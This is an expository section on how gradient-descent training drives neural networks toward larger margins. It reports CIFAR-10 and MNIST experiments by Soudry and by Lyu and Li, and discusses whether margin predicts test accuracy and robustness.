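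### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The best-known measurements date from 2017 to 2019 and use small image datasets. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with momentum, a constant step size and no weight decay. The table shows the norm of the last layer's weights. The validation columns are for images that the network did not train on.

| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
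|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm grows almost logarithmically. It rose by 3.2 per unit of the natural logarithm of the epoch number between epochs 50 and 400, and by 3.1 between epochs 400 and 4,000. The training loss fits the theory less well. In the table, it fell about 3,300-fold while the number of epochs grew 80-fold, much faster than the approximate 1/t decay that Soudry and colleagues describe.

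The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell, although not at every step. Soudry's theorem for linear models predicts this combination. If the max-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation example, that example's score becomes more negative as the weights grow, and its logistic loss rises like log t. The classifier makes fewer mistakes, but with more confidence in those that remain. If misclassified images had accounted for all of the validation loss, the average loss on each would have risen from 4.2 to 13. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the validation error, rather than the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

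Curves like these agree with the theory but do not test its assumptions, and this run does not even meet the assumption about the loss. Lyu and Li's theorem requires the average loss to fall below a threshold, which is 0.000014 for CIFAR-10. After 4,000 epochs the loss was still about twice that, although the network had been classifying every training image correctly for a long time.

The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* behaved similarly. As its training loss and training error went to zero, the validation loss eventually rose while the validation error slowly improved. Lowering the step size at any point slowed the fall of the training loss but typically improved accuracy on new images. Since the training error reached zero, the features entering the last layer must have become linearly separable. The theorem on SGD requires fixed inputs,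 but these features kept changing as the earlier layers trained.

Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and measured its normalized margin, which is the margin divided by the product of the layers' norms. They trained one version with biases in every layer and another with biases only in the first layer, which makes the network homogeneous. With a constant step size of 0.01, both versions fitted the data after about 100 epochs. The normalized margin kept growing after that, but it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

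To speed this up, they divided the step size by the previous epoch's loss and adjusted it whenever the loss rose. The loss then fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, so they had to rewrite the loss computation. The table tracks the homogeneous version.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
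| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

At a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, already tiny by ordinary standards, the network had less than 5% of its final margin, and the margin was still rising when training ended. At the theoretical rate of roughly 1/t, gradient descent with a constant step size would need on the order of 10⁸⁸⁰ steps to reach the final loss. For this network, the limit in the theorem is therefore of little use for predicting the result of a run of normal length.

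Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes a sharper test of the max-margin idea. After a network has fitted its data, researchers would track the normalized margin of the last layer's input features and check whether the last layer turns toward the support vector machine for those features. The second measurement is feasible because finding the support vector machine is a convex problem, whereas the maximum margin of a whole deep network is hard to compute. Diaz-Rodriguez credits Lyu and Li with showing both trends, but Lyu and Li's experiments measured margins, accuracy and robustness, and did not compare the weights with a support vector machine.

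### Does a larger margin predict better accuracy?

Theory gives some reason to expect it. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes a bound by Bartlett and colleagues on the error that a network makes on new data. For any margin γ, the bound adds a measure of how often training examples fall short of γ to a term of order

(product of the layers' spectral norms) / (γ√m),

where m is the number of training examples. According to *When Quantum Meets AI*, later work found margin-based measures among the strongest predictors of accuracy on new data.

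*Neural Expansion* (2026) makes a more local argument using a "generalization interval", a version of the margin that depends on the direction in which an input moves. To first order, the interval is at least the margin minus a small allowance, divided by the rate at which the network's outputs change in that direction. The paper cites Lyu and Li to help explain why training should lengthen these intervals. But doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margin and the rate of change, so this lower bound improves only if the margin grows relative to that rate.

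In the MNIST runs, the normalized margin grew 21-fold while test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%, or about 20 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, Lyu and Li saw the margin of a 14-layer convolutional network grow with long training while its test accuracy changed only slightly. These results are consistent with the bound, which only limits how large the error can be. They suggest that, once a network is accurate, its margin is a poor guide to whether more training will improve test accuracy.

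The larger margin made the network more robust to changes in its input images. Lyu and Li measured how far an image has to move before the network misclassifies it. Longer training increased this distance on both training and test images, but not in proportion to the margin. On test images, the curves for the five stages in the table were almost indistinguishable at distances below 0.2. At larger distances, the gains were clear up to epoch 935, but the final 9,000 epochs added little or nothing at some distances.

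A positive margin alone does not show that a network will be accurate on new data, because large networks can also fit random labels. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle calls many generalization measures fragile, argues that researchers should use such measures to compare training runs, not as tight guarantees. The theorems concern the smallest margin, which a single mislabelled training image can determine. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tests predictors of the gap between performance on training and new data, one of which uses the tenth percentile of the margins instead.
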